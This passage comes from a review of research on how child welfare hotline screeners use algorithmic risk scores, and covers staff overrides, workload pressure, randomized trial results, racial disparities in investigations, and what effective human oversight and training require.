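When the score matched the team's provisional view, the discussion ended. Caseworkers said that a low score "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next referral. No one in any of the transcripts questioned a score that matched the team's view.

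Caseworkers had trouble interpreting scores in the middle of the range. One team could not decide whether a complex referral justified an investigation and opened the score, but the 8 they found did not help. In another discussion, a caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me," and another described such scores as "useless." The 8 looked like a toss-up, but the chart on the same screen put the chance of entering care below 5 percent. Caseworkers discussed only the number on the dial, not the percentages.

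Allegheny's staff had similar trouble. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the tool came into use. Staff generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14. Yet all four supervisors and several screeners said they turned to the score when unsure about a referral, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry. So the score helped with a doubtful referral only if it was high or low.

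### Reasons for departing from a score

Douglas County's caseworkers talked most about scores that surprised them. They usually attributed the surprise to a weakness in the tool and kept their decision. Their explanations fell into three groups.

Staff thought the model gave too much weight to a family's past. One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the family's earlier problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a child had been hurt in a fight with her mother. A caseworker pointed out that without the family's record the score "would be a 1," because the model did not use the current report.

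Caseworkers also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. They thought alcohol had inflated the score of a family whose parents had been sober for two weeks. They also cited information that was not available to the model. They closed four referrals despite the scores because a social worker was already in touch with the family or the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counselor. In a case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, a caseworker noted that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school.

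Some of these reasons are better than others. The complaint about the current report was correct. The one about alcohol was a guess, since nobody in the room knew the model's weights. The argument that old problems are over is the hardest to judge. Developers use old reports because families with many of them are more likely to lose a child to foster care later, so a team that sets the history aside discards most of what the score adds. The team may still be right about this family, but it needs evidence that things have changed, and the passage of time alone is weak evidence.

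Allegheny's staff gave some stronger reasons for disagreeing with a score. In each case, they knew a specific fact that the model lacked and could explain how it changed their assessment. In one referral, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because the caller had described worrying behavior by a relative who was visiting the home. Screeners also watched for what they called retaliation reports, in which separated parents keep reporting each other and each call adds to the family's history.

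### What staff know about the tool

To judge whether a score has missed something, a worker needs to know what goes into it. Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed 18 of Allegheny's screeners in early 2017, and 17 agreed that they understood what the score predicted, while 16 said they understood the data behind it. Only nine were confident that it assessed risk accurately. The survey took place during the software fault, and 13 screeners said they occasionally saw scores that seemed wrong.

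When Kawakami and colleagues visited several years later, most screeners and supervisors knew very little about how the tool worked. The county published technical reports on its website but told staff little because it worried they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff remembered brief training on how to run the tool, and one screener asked the researchers which factors the tool used.

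Staff experimented with the tool by betting on what a score would be before running it, and by running a referral with and without a certain relative to see how much that person affected the score. They also compared notes across the open office when a score made no sense. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run, with no apparent change in the inputs.

Staff had learned correctly that earlier referrals and a very young alleged victim raise the score. They also thought that more people on a referral always meant a higher score, but additional children lower it. A supervisor thought that receiving public assistance raised scores, although the county had dropped those records from the model in November 2018. Douglas County's caseworkers similarly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but their model did not use it.

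Wrong beliefs about the model matter because staff use them to decide when to discount a score. A supervisor who thinks a score of 19 reflects a family's use of food stamps will dismiss it for a reason that does not apply. This is a good reason to tell staff more, but the county's worry also has some support. One participant, who knew that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that might raise the score unfairly. Withholding the model's details did not prevent this, but publishing every weight to staff might make it more common.

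Another drawback of the guessing games is that they teach staff to predict the score, which is a different skill from predicting harm to a child. A screener who gets very good at the game will rarely be surprised by a score and will learn little from it.

### Two different questions

Even a well-informed screener may find that the score doesn't measure what they want to know, which is whether the child is safe now. The model predicts possible removal over the next two years. A county staff member told Hornby Zeller Associates in the first months that workers took "risk" to mean imminent serious harm, which was not its meaning in the tool.

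The county chose the longer horizon to make screeners think beyond the immediate allegation. Kawakami and colleagues found that some staff refused to consider long-term risk. Others were willing to consider it but did not know how to combine it with what the caller had told them. One screener shared the critics' objection that the agency's own involvement raises the chance of removal.

Suppose a school reports a 15-year-old for truancy and the family's long record produces a score of 19. The model may correctly predict that the family is likely to have a child removed within two years. The screener may still recommend closing the referral because she judges, perhaps also correctly, that missing school does not put a 15-year-old in danger this week. The law may favor her view. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, point out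 that a prediction that ignores the current report does not fully match the legal standard for screening, which concerns harm or imminent risk.

### Pressure and workload

Staff also follow or disregard scores for reasons that have little to do with the family. In Allegheny, an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often supervisors overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody had told staff how many overrides were too many, but several believed they had exceeded the limit in some months. Some admitted that they occasionally went along with a high score they disagreed with, and one explained, "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

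Supervisors who did this then heard complaints from the investigators who had to visit the family. The supervisors could not easily explain their reasons, because investigators never see the score. Staff had also lost interest in reporting scores that looked wrong, since they usually got a reply explaining why the score was correct, and some had stopped reporting them. Staff said they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they were used to it and partly because they had given up on improving it.

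Workload also affects how staff act on scores. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor close a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload on the Screening*, an anonymous manuscript, examines this pattern in records from 2017 to 2022 in a northeastern county with the same protocols as Allegheny. It treats a score of 15 or more as a recommendation to investigate and a lower score as a recommendation to close. By that definition, which is the researchers' and not the county's, final decisions departed from the score 36 percent of the time.

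Staff departed from the scores more often when the agency had unusually few or unusually many open cases. In quiet periods they investigated more low-scoring families, and in busy periods they closed more high-scoring referrals. The evidence for the busy-period pattern is weaker. The published coefficients put the turning point somewhere between about 1,800 and 2,600 open cases, and the county averaged about 1,900, so the data may include few days above it. The manuscript presents the adjustment as a strength, because overloaded investigators take longer to finish. Adjusting to workload is a reasonable way to run an agency, but it does not make a child referred in a busy month any safer.

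Tools can also create work for staff. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on two years of fieldwork at another child welfare agency, found that caseworkers did extra work to repair the disruption caused by faulty tools but had no extra time for it.

### How much scores change decisions

The Douglas County transcripts contain only two decisions that a high score changed, and in both the team reconsidered evidence it already had. In the first, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations and noted that nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After a score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, the team messaged the colleagues handling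 the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring referrals more often overall, and found no significant association. Their estimate is imprecise, though. Given the data, the odds of an investigation could be three times higher at a score of 20 than at a score of 1, or about six times lower. The transcripts are better evidence here than the regression, but they come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and from caseworkers who knew they were on camera.

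Staff accounts of their own habits are less reliable. An Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the default.

Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners' decisions overall match predicted removal risk more closely than they did before the tool, and that screeners use it cautiously. The contrast with Douglas County may come from differences in defaults, monitoring of overrides or years of use, but no study has separated the effects of these factors.

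Haim and Vaithianathan studied the effect of showing a score without any default. An unnamed large western county introduced a tool in December 2021 for teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The data cover about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child in one referral. The main analyses use between 6,845 and 22,804 of them.

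Teams with scores investigated fewer low-risk referrals and seemed more likely to send low-risk families to an informal assessment instead. With full statistical controls, teams that used the score investigated low-risk referrals about 9 percentage points less often, but this may overstate the tool's effect because teams chose when to consult it. When referrals are compared by whether a score was available at all, the drop is only about 4 points and statistically uncertain. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that scores did not lead to more investigations of high-risk families, though the same comparison shows a rate about 5 points higher for the "high" category. The effects are small, and the estimates depend on the method used.

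After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both. That gap is in the opposite direction from the estimated effect, so something other than the score must explain it. The researchers compared decisions under the same supervisors to reduce the influence of such factors. They could not check whether the gap existed before the tool, because the earlier records did not reliably distinguish morning from afternoon sessions.

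The effect faded after the first months, even as teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had learned from the tool, that they had started to open the score but ignore it, or that the model had become less accurate. The first explanation would be good news but hard to detect. Caseworkers signed up for sessions to suit their schedules, so anyone who learned from the scores in a morning session could apply the lesson in an afternoon session without them, and the difference between the sessions would shrink.

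Color may have influenced staff too. The county's screen showed each score in one of five colored bands, from green to red, but the county did not tell staff how to respond to any of them. Families who scored just inside the red band were more likely to be investigated than families just below it in orange, though their predicted risks were almost the same. Investigations did not rise at the other three lines between bands, and at one they unexpectedly fell. An increase at one line out of four could be chance, but if it is real, staff were reacting to the color red rather than to any difference between the families.

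### Why agreement and disagreement are hard to read

The rate at which staff depart from scores proves little about whether human judgment is working, though agencies sometimes cite it as evidence. In the northeastern county, the rate was 36 percent, and staff investigated about 48 percent of referrals. If their decisions had been unrelated to the scores, they would have departed from them about half the time. But staff who read the same old reports that the model uses would agree with it more often than that, even if they never looked at the score. A rate of 36 percent could therefore come from staff who weigh the score carefully or from staff who ignore it.

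A screener who ignores scores is not checking them. Suppose she gets a vague call about a family with a score of 19 and closes the referral because the caller did not describe anything alarming. She could instead have opened the old reports, seen that they concerned a stepfather who has since moved away, and closed the referral for that reason. Only in the second case would she have checked whether the score reflected a current risk, but the agency's records would look much the same in both unless a default required the supervisor to write down a reason.

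A screener who always agrees with the score isn't checking it, and this is hard to notice because nothing looks wrong. In Douglas County, teams stopped discussing a case once their view matched the score. When Hornby Zeller Associates asked Allegheny's screeners whether they searched the records more thoroughly after a high score, 11 of 18 said they rarely or never did, mostly because they had already searched. That is sensible if the first search was good. But if the screener and the model rely on the same old reports, they can make the same mistake, and the matching score will make her more confident in it.

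## Whether final human judgment improves outcomes

Researchers have also looked at what happened to children after screening, because how often staff depart from a score does not show whether their decisions protect children. These studies make three comparisons that people often confuse. Comparing staff who have a score with staff who have none shows whether an agency gains by adopting the tool. Comparing staff who have a score with the score alone shows whether human judgment adds anything. Comparing groups of families, such as Black and white families, shows who gains and who loses.

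Suppose that 100 of the children reported to a county this year will be badly hurt unless someone investigates. With the same number of investigations, staff would identify 60 of them on their own and 70 with the help of a score, while the score alone would identify 75. The tool then helps staff find ten more children, but because staff make the final decision, five fewer are found than if the score alone decided. If most of the ten are white, the tool may also widen a gap between racial groups.

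### Staff with a score and staff without one

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomized trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning, read each new report aloud and then opened the tool. It showed a score from 1 to 20 for a little over half of the children, chosen at random by the software, and no score for the rest. The county encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and the score did not set a default decision. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73 percent of the cases where the tool showed one. The model behind the score predicted removal from home within two years, mostly from past child protection records, and did not use the current report.

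The trial covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions.

Staff investigated about 30 percent of referrals in each group, but children whose scores staff could see had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. That estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 39 percent. Its p-value is 0.068, so if showing the score made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100.

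The trial's main measure is a "harm index" that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits involving drugs and emergency visits that ordinary care would have prevented. Grimon and Mills put the six counts on a common scale and average them. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than children who did not, so the effect is about a ninth of that difference.

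Much of the effect seems to come from a small number of children who fared very badly. About 1.5 percent of the children without scores (about 31 of 2,098) fell into the worst 1 percent of the index, compared with roughly 0.6 percent of those with scores (about 16 of 2,583). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They had registered the six hospital measures before the trial, but not a way of combining them. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, though a simple count of separate visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.10).

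The trial also had technical problems. The developers' team, which ran the software, accidentally overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, and the researchers excluded those children. In March 2021 the team tried to fix the error and caused two more. The team moved 80 children from the group without scores into the group with them. It also began assigning siblings one by one if the records listed no mother, and showed scores for the whole family if any sibling was assigned to the group with scores. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of having no scores shown, instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjust for the size of these families. If they also assume that the children who switched groups had none of the six kinds of visit, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.04 and the p-value rises to 0.10.

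Staff investigated high-scoring families about as often as low-scoring ones, with or without the tool, so they did not get these results by following the score. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found an injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited when staff had a score and 6 percent when staff did not. Children whose referrals staff closed also had less harm later if staff had seen a score.

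Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summing up the family's past, which left the team more time to discuss what had changed. The meeting notes give this some support. When teams had a score, they mentioned siblings or custody in about 63 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent without one, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior." Almost all of the benefit came from difficult referrals, such as the half in which the notes recorded some uncertainty. But the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number simply reminded staff to consider the family's history. If so, a question on a form might work nearly as well as a model.

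The trial's findings may not apply to every agency because the county is 92 percent white and richer than average, and its teams spent about 20 minutes on each referral. The software could not score about 9 percent of calls, including emergencies that went straight to investigation, so the trial does not cover the most urgent reports. The trial found that scores had no effect on child removals, but it was too small to settle the question, with only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15 percent change.

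Douglas County's trial offers less evidence. Grimon and Mills summarize the evaluation by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on what happened to children later. Such effects were also harder to detect because the county assigned scores by team and day, not by family, so a family that was reported again could move between groups. If staff had a one-half chance of seeing the score for each report, there was a seven-in-eight chance that they would see a score at least once for a family reported three times. Few such families would remain in a comparison group whose scores staff never saw.

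Allegheny County introduced its tool for all discretionary referrals at once in August 2016, so researchers there can only compare the periods before and after. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did this in a 2019 evaluation commissioned by the county. They extended the earlier trends and compared them with the decisions staff made over the next 17 months. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the results suggested that decisions to investigate had become more accurate, especially for white children, but the study had limited power to detect effects. Decisions to close referrals may have become slightly less accurate.

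Rittenhouse and colleagues analyze a longer period, from 2010 to 2019, and find that decisions to close and to investigate referrals both improved after the tool arrived. In their analysis, a false negative is a closed referral from which a child entered foster care within six months. False negatives fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. A false positive is an investigation after which no child entered care within six months. False positives fell by about 4 percent for both groups, or by 18 percent if they are instead defined as investigations that substantiated nothing. They became more common over the same years among the abuse referrals that state law requires the county to investigate, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement.

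In all but one of these figures, removal serves as evidence of harm. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes courts remove only children who have been mistreated. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts get this wrong, so the comparison over time still holds. That is reasonable, but the model is also designed to predict removal, so this measure still favors the score.

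Removal from home may often be a poor measure of harm. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, quote an Allegheny caseworker who believed that most foster care placements did not involve abuse. The caseworker gave the example of a child who refuses to go home after a quarrel, so the police take custody and a court has to find the child a place. The researchers did not test this claim against the records. The Colorado hospital data avoid the problem of using removal to measure harm, but they miss neglect that never brings a child to a hospital.

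The tools' developers also took part in this research. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who co-wrote the Allegheny study, helped build the Allegheny tool and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, along with interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, but Vaithianathan's research center did, and it also assigned the families to groups and supplied the scores. The hospital records came separately from the state's hospital association, which makes the Colorado results easier to trust.

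### Staff with a score and the score alone

In the Colorado trial, the law did not allow the score alone to decide any family's referral. For example, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history and scores 1. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided, using the children whose scores staff could not see. They assumed that the highest-scoring 30 percent of children would be investigated, the same share that staff investigated.

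Suppose there are 1,000 such children. Staff investigated 300 of them, and the rule would also select 300 for investigation, but only 100 children are on both lists and 500 are on neither. For these 600 children, the rule would lead to the same decision that staff made, so the researchers use what actually happened.

That leaves 200 children whom staff investigated and the rule would have skipped, and 200 whom staff skipped and the rule would have investigated. For the children the rule would have skipped, the researchers assume that going without an investigation would have done no harm. For those it would have added, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped. The researchers try a range of values. For each child they take the recorded harm y, subtract an assumed benefit R, and stop at the level of a child with no relevant hospital visits:

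estimated harm = max(y − R, lowest possible harm).

These assumptions favor the score and guarantee that the rule does at least as well as staff without a score. Staff who had the score still did slightly better than the rule for any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, although the difference could be due to chance. Above that, the two did about equally well. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

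A tie between staff and the rule, in a comparison that favors the score, is moderately good evidence for keeping staff in charge. But only the results for staff with and without scores come from random assignment. The rule's results depend on assumptions, including that an investigation helps every child by the same amount. The model also ignored the current report, while staff heard every report. This gave staff a large advantage, part of which they would lose against a model like Allegheny's, which has used the allegations since 2018.

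The Allegheny data do not settle the question either, because Stapleton and colleagues got different answers from different versions of the data.

### Black and white families

Before Allegheny introduced the tool, its staff investigated referrals involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Some of the original gap may have been justified if the Black children in these referrals were in more danger, so the researchers also compared children with the same estimated chance of entering foster care if left at home. Among these children, the gap fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points.

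Among the 29 screeners who had handled enough calls in both periods, a few had very large gaps before 2016, and the gap also varied less from one screener to another afterward. Across the county, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced but then partly widened again. The improvement lasted only among the highest-scoring referrals.

The gap in removals narrowed as well. To separate the tool's effect from other changes, the researchers compared discretionary referrals with abuse referrals that staff must investigate whatever the score. If a new policy or a change in the courts had reduced removals of Black children generally, the gap should have narrowed in both groups. It hardly changed among the mandatory referrals and narrowed by 1.7 points more among the discretionary ones. The original gap was about 3.5 points, so this is a reduction of 48 percent. The county's 2024 summary gives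 73 percent, a figure from an earlier draft. The published estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak support for so large a change.

The false negative rates suggest that the gap narrowed partly because staff investigated more white families at high risk of removal, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black families lost a child. Missed cases fell by 22 percent for white children and by 11 percent for Black children. Supporters of the tool can count this as protection that white children had lacked, but critics who think agencies remove too many children will see less value in it.

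Cheng and colleagues, who had no part in building the tool, estimated how large the racial gap in investigations would have been if the score had decided alone. They considered a rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, the point at which the first version of the software labeled a family "high" risk. From August 2016 to May 2018, this rule would have led to investigations of 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points.

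The county later sent better data, and Stapleton and colleagues ran the analysis again. The main result held, as the new figures show:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, same period as staff with the tool | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

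The corrected figures also weaken the case for the cutoff of 15 and the comparison based on it. Cheng and colleagues chose that cutoff partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as staff had ordered. In the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of 58 percent of all children, well above the rate for staff in either group. Part of the score's larger gap between groups may therefore come from the higher number of investigations. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the researchers had found in the original data that staff decisions were less disparate than the score at every cutoff from 10 to 20. However, the gap at 15 was the second largest in that range.

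In the new data, the gap also barely changed when the tool arrived, falling from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger fall, but they counted referrals instead of children, looked back six and a half years instead of 19 months, and followed decisions for longer afterward. The small change in the new data makes it doubtful that staff "reduced" the score's disparities, as in the original paper's title, because the gap in their decisions was already smaller than the score's before they saw any scores. Staff may have corrected the score for Black families, or they may have largely carried on as before.

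Some caseworkers said they accounted for bias in who gets reported. Others said they did not consider race, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Cheng and colleagues do not claim to know whether the tool caused any change, because the county introduced it everywhere at once while other policies were changing.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the score-only comparison is "purely theoretical," because the county never meant the tool to run without people. This is a fair objection to using the 20-point gap to describe the tool's effect on families. But the comparison still shows what staff contribute, which matters to an agency considering cutting screeners or making the score harder to override. Both findings can be true, because staff may have treated Black and white families more alike with the score than without it, while decisions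 based on the score alone may have treated them less alike than either.

The Colorado trial provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since only 170 of its children were recorded as Black. Without scores, staff investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Among children with below-average scores, the gap was about 43 points, and the tool removed nearly all of it. That estimate depends on splitting the scores at the midpoint, which leaves as few as 23 Black children in a group. The analysis that Grimon and Mills registered in advance uses the full range of scores, and the effect it finds is smaller and could easily be due to chance.

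Their estimates also suggest that the score helped girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children most, but these differences are not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported them as significant because of a software error, which the researchers have since corrected. In their simulation, relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than staff decisions did, without protecting them better.

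### Whether a high score should trigger an investigation

If staff do better with a score, an agency still has to decide how strongly to encourage them to follow it. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of what they found to Allegheny's default to investigate. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap in investigations shrank by 6.0 points, from 9.2. False negatives fell at these scores for both Black and white children, but hardly changed at lower scores.

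The downside was more investigations that did not lead to a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues think this was worthwhile because a child left in a dangerous home suffers more than a family visited unnecessarily, and because some visits lead to useful services. They also found that the share of high-scoring referrals with an unsubstantiated investigation fell. But they had no data on how much the extra investigations harmed families, so their view that the benefits outweigh the harm is as much a value judgment as a finding.

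The default may also not have caused all of the change. The researchers recalculated every score with a later version of the model, so some families in their top group had a lower score on the screen at the time and no default. Counts by De-Arteaga and her co-authors also show that the "mandatory" label was missing from most of the referrals that qualified for it through 2017, although the researchers write that the software fault affected only a small fraction of referrals. The label can therefore explain only part of the improvement in those years.

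Grimon and Mills tested the case for a mandatory threshold by looking at the children whom staff in Colorado chose not to investigate. When staff could not see the score, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so requiring an investigation of every such family might have prevented much of that harm. When staff could see the score, the index for uninvestigated children with a 20 was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Staff still closed many of these referrals, but they closed the safer ones, so a threshold would have added many investigations and prevented little harm.

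This result is also uncertain (p = 0.07), because few children had a score of 20 and no investigation. It may apply mainly to agencies that work as this one did. Five people who discuss a family for 20 minutes can probably judge which children with a score of 20 are in danger better than a screener and a supervisor with a queue of calls can, so a default may do more good in a busier office. Neither study tested this, because neither compared showing a score with a default to showing the same score without one.

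Rittenhouse is working with other researchers on a study of investigations around Allegheny's cutoff. Families who score 17 and 18 are nearly alike, but investigation is the default only for those who score 18. If children just above the cutoff do better afterward than children just below it, the extra investigations are probably helping, at least for families near the cutoff.

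## What an effective human check needs and how to measure it

Agencies usually answer worries about wrong scores by saying that a person makes the decision, and many governments have made this a rule. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that officials keep their discretion. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. Officials often follow wrong advice and override good advice, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

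In this view the rules also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable. The agency and the vendor can point to the person who signed off, so a frontline worker with little control over the tool takes the blame when it fails. Green would instead require the agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

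Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that critics find it ironic that organizations often buy algorithmic systems to outdo human judgment, then appoint the same fallible humans to supervise them. Allegheny County's model developers point to the low-risk families that screeners used to investigate unnecessarily, yet the county relies on screeners to catch the model's mistakes.

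The best reply is that people and models tend to make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Allegheny's screeners made up for scores that were too low, as Green acknowledges. In the Colorado trial, staff who had a score did at least about as well as the score would have done alone. Grimon and Mills attribute this partly to conditions in that county, where staff had information the model lacked, understood what went into it, could choose whether to consult it, and made decisions in groups. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from people without these advantages. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use machine advice, and 20 of them tested novices.

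This reply rebuts the claim that people cannot do the job, but only for offices that work like the ones studied. It does not address the complaint about legitimacy. Even a screener who catches every wrong input cannot change the fact that the model predicts a child's removal from home instead of harm, and people who are assured that a person decides may never ask about it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that for oversight to work, the overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when to do so, have control over their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. A screener who is exhausted, uninformed or afraid of her manager fails to meet at least one of these conditions, regardless of the written procedures.

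### Information and knowledge of the model

A screener's advantage over the model comes from the call, which can give her information the model doesn't have. A screener who relies only on the records the model uses has little to add. The model weighs those records the same way every time, so unless an input is wrong, departing from it based on the records alone usually makes the judgment less consistent.

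That advantage is smaller in Allegheny than it was in Colorado because Allegheny's model uses the allegations. If a screener there hears that the parents use drugs and decides that the score must be too low, she may be counting the same fact twice. Her only extra information is detail that no data field captures, such as that the child spent last night alone or that the caller has not seen the family since spring.

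Extra information does not always improve a prediction. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) studied 277 families at a Midwestern agency that helps parents get their children back. It trained models to predict which children would not return to their parents. The most accurate model built on standard risk questionnaires found 17 percent of these cases. A model built on the topics in caseworkers' notes found 36 percent, but a coin toss would have found about half. The notes did help explain why cases turned out as they did. A person may get more from a note than software that reduces it to topics, and these cases were long past the hotline stage. Still, the result suggests that a vivid account can help explain a case without reliably predicting its outcome.

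To use what she hears, the screener has to know what event the model predicts and which records it uses, but she does not need to know its formula. *Sibyl* (2021) had a county's screening teams try out a score on real past referrals and found that they did not understand its meaning well enough to use it.

Whether agencies should explain each individual score is less clear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving overseers the system's confidence, main drivers and limits at the moment of decision. But Raees and Papangelis found that listing the features behind a recommendation, showing similar examples or displaying the machine's uncertainty had no clear effect on whether people relied on it in the right cases. Explanations often made people rely on it too much. Giving staff general facts about the model may be safer. Telling Douglas County's caseworkers that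 their model did not use criminal records would have corrected a real mistake, while a chart of the factors behind a score of 17 might mainly make the score more convincing.

### Time and authority

Checking a score takes more time than agreeing with it. Suppose a family has five earlier reports that each take four minutes to read, and the screener has ten minutes before the next call. She cannot find out whether the reports justify the score, so she will probably accept it or fall back on her first impression. Grimon and Mills write that child protection workers must choose within minutes which families to investigate. Overseers in other fields have the same problem. Green told the *Financial Times*, in comments about automated bans of Gmail accounts, that the people who review such decisions are "on a tight schedule" with many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical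 problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting a machine's output quickly instead of thinking carefully. A hotline that counts closed referrals per shift has such a target, even if nobody meant it to affect how staff use the score.

Authority means that a worker's decision to depart from the score takes effect, and that she is not penalized for it if her reasons were sound. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. A screener's recommendation becomes a pseudo-option if her supervisor reinstates the default by habit. Gaube and colleagues think the worst case is oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, because it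 creates an illusion of control.

Formal permission to override is therefore not enough. Allegheny's supervisors could override any default, but the monthly meeting about overrides led some to follow scores they disagreed with. An agency needs to review overrides, since some will be mistakes, but it could remove much of the pressure to agree by using the same meeting to review a random sample of decisions that followed the score. Supervisors could then be questioned about a decision whether or not they had overridden the default.

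### A second opinion

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the few measures that helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Another was making people think before accepting the machine's answer, for example by having them decide first.

A second opinion helps to the extent that the second person makes different mistakes from the first. If two people each miss 20 percent of wrong scores, and do so independently, only 4 percent of wrong scores will get past both. If the second person simply trusts the first, 20 percent will still get through. A supervisor who opens a file that already shows the score, the default and the screener's recommendation is closer to the second case. Agencies can make her check more effective by having her read the call notes and form a view before she sees the rest.

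Group discussion, as in Colorado, works similarly if members speak before the score appears. Grimon and Mills found that the tool narrowed gaps between groups of families more when teams were larger. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so something else about the larger teams may explain the difference.

### Training for critical use

*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes how researchers began designing training materials with Allegheny's staff after finding how little the staff knew about their tool.

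It is hard to say what such training should teach. Most experiments mark each decision right or wrong, and call a person's reliance on the machine "appropriate" if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Hotline decisions cannot be marked this way because there is no set of correct answers to compare them with. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard based on how the person reasons, called "critical use", which is the ability to weigh a prediction against what the person knows and the model does not. A screener can therefore use a score of 19 critically and still follow it, for example after checking that the man named in the old reports still lives with the family.

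A randomized online experiment tested this kind of training for child maltreatment screening. Novices worked through practice cases at an accelerated pace, with a score to help them and no real families affected. With practice, they came to disagree with the score in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the story of each case, which was not an input to the model, to learn when to rely on the score.

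This is encouraging for agencies that lose staff quickly, because it suggests that new screeners don't need years of experience to learn when to disagree with a score. But resembling experienced workers is a modest goal, since Allegheny's senior screeners were no better than junior ones at correcting wrong scores. The novices also had no queue of calls and no supervisor who might object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases the trainers know the system got wrong. At a hotline, many of these cases should have scores that are too high, since staff have had the most trouble with those.

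### Why blame favors investigation

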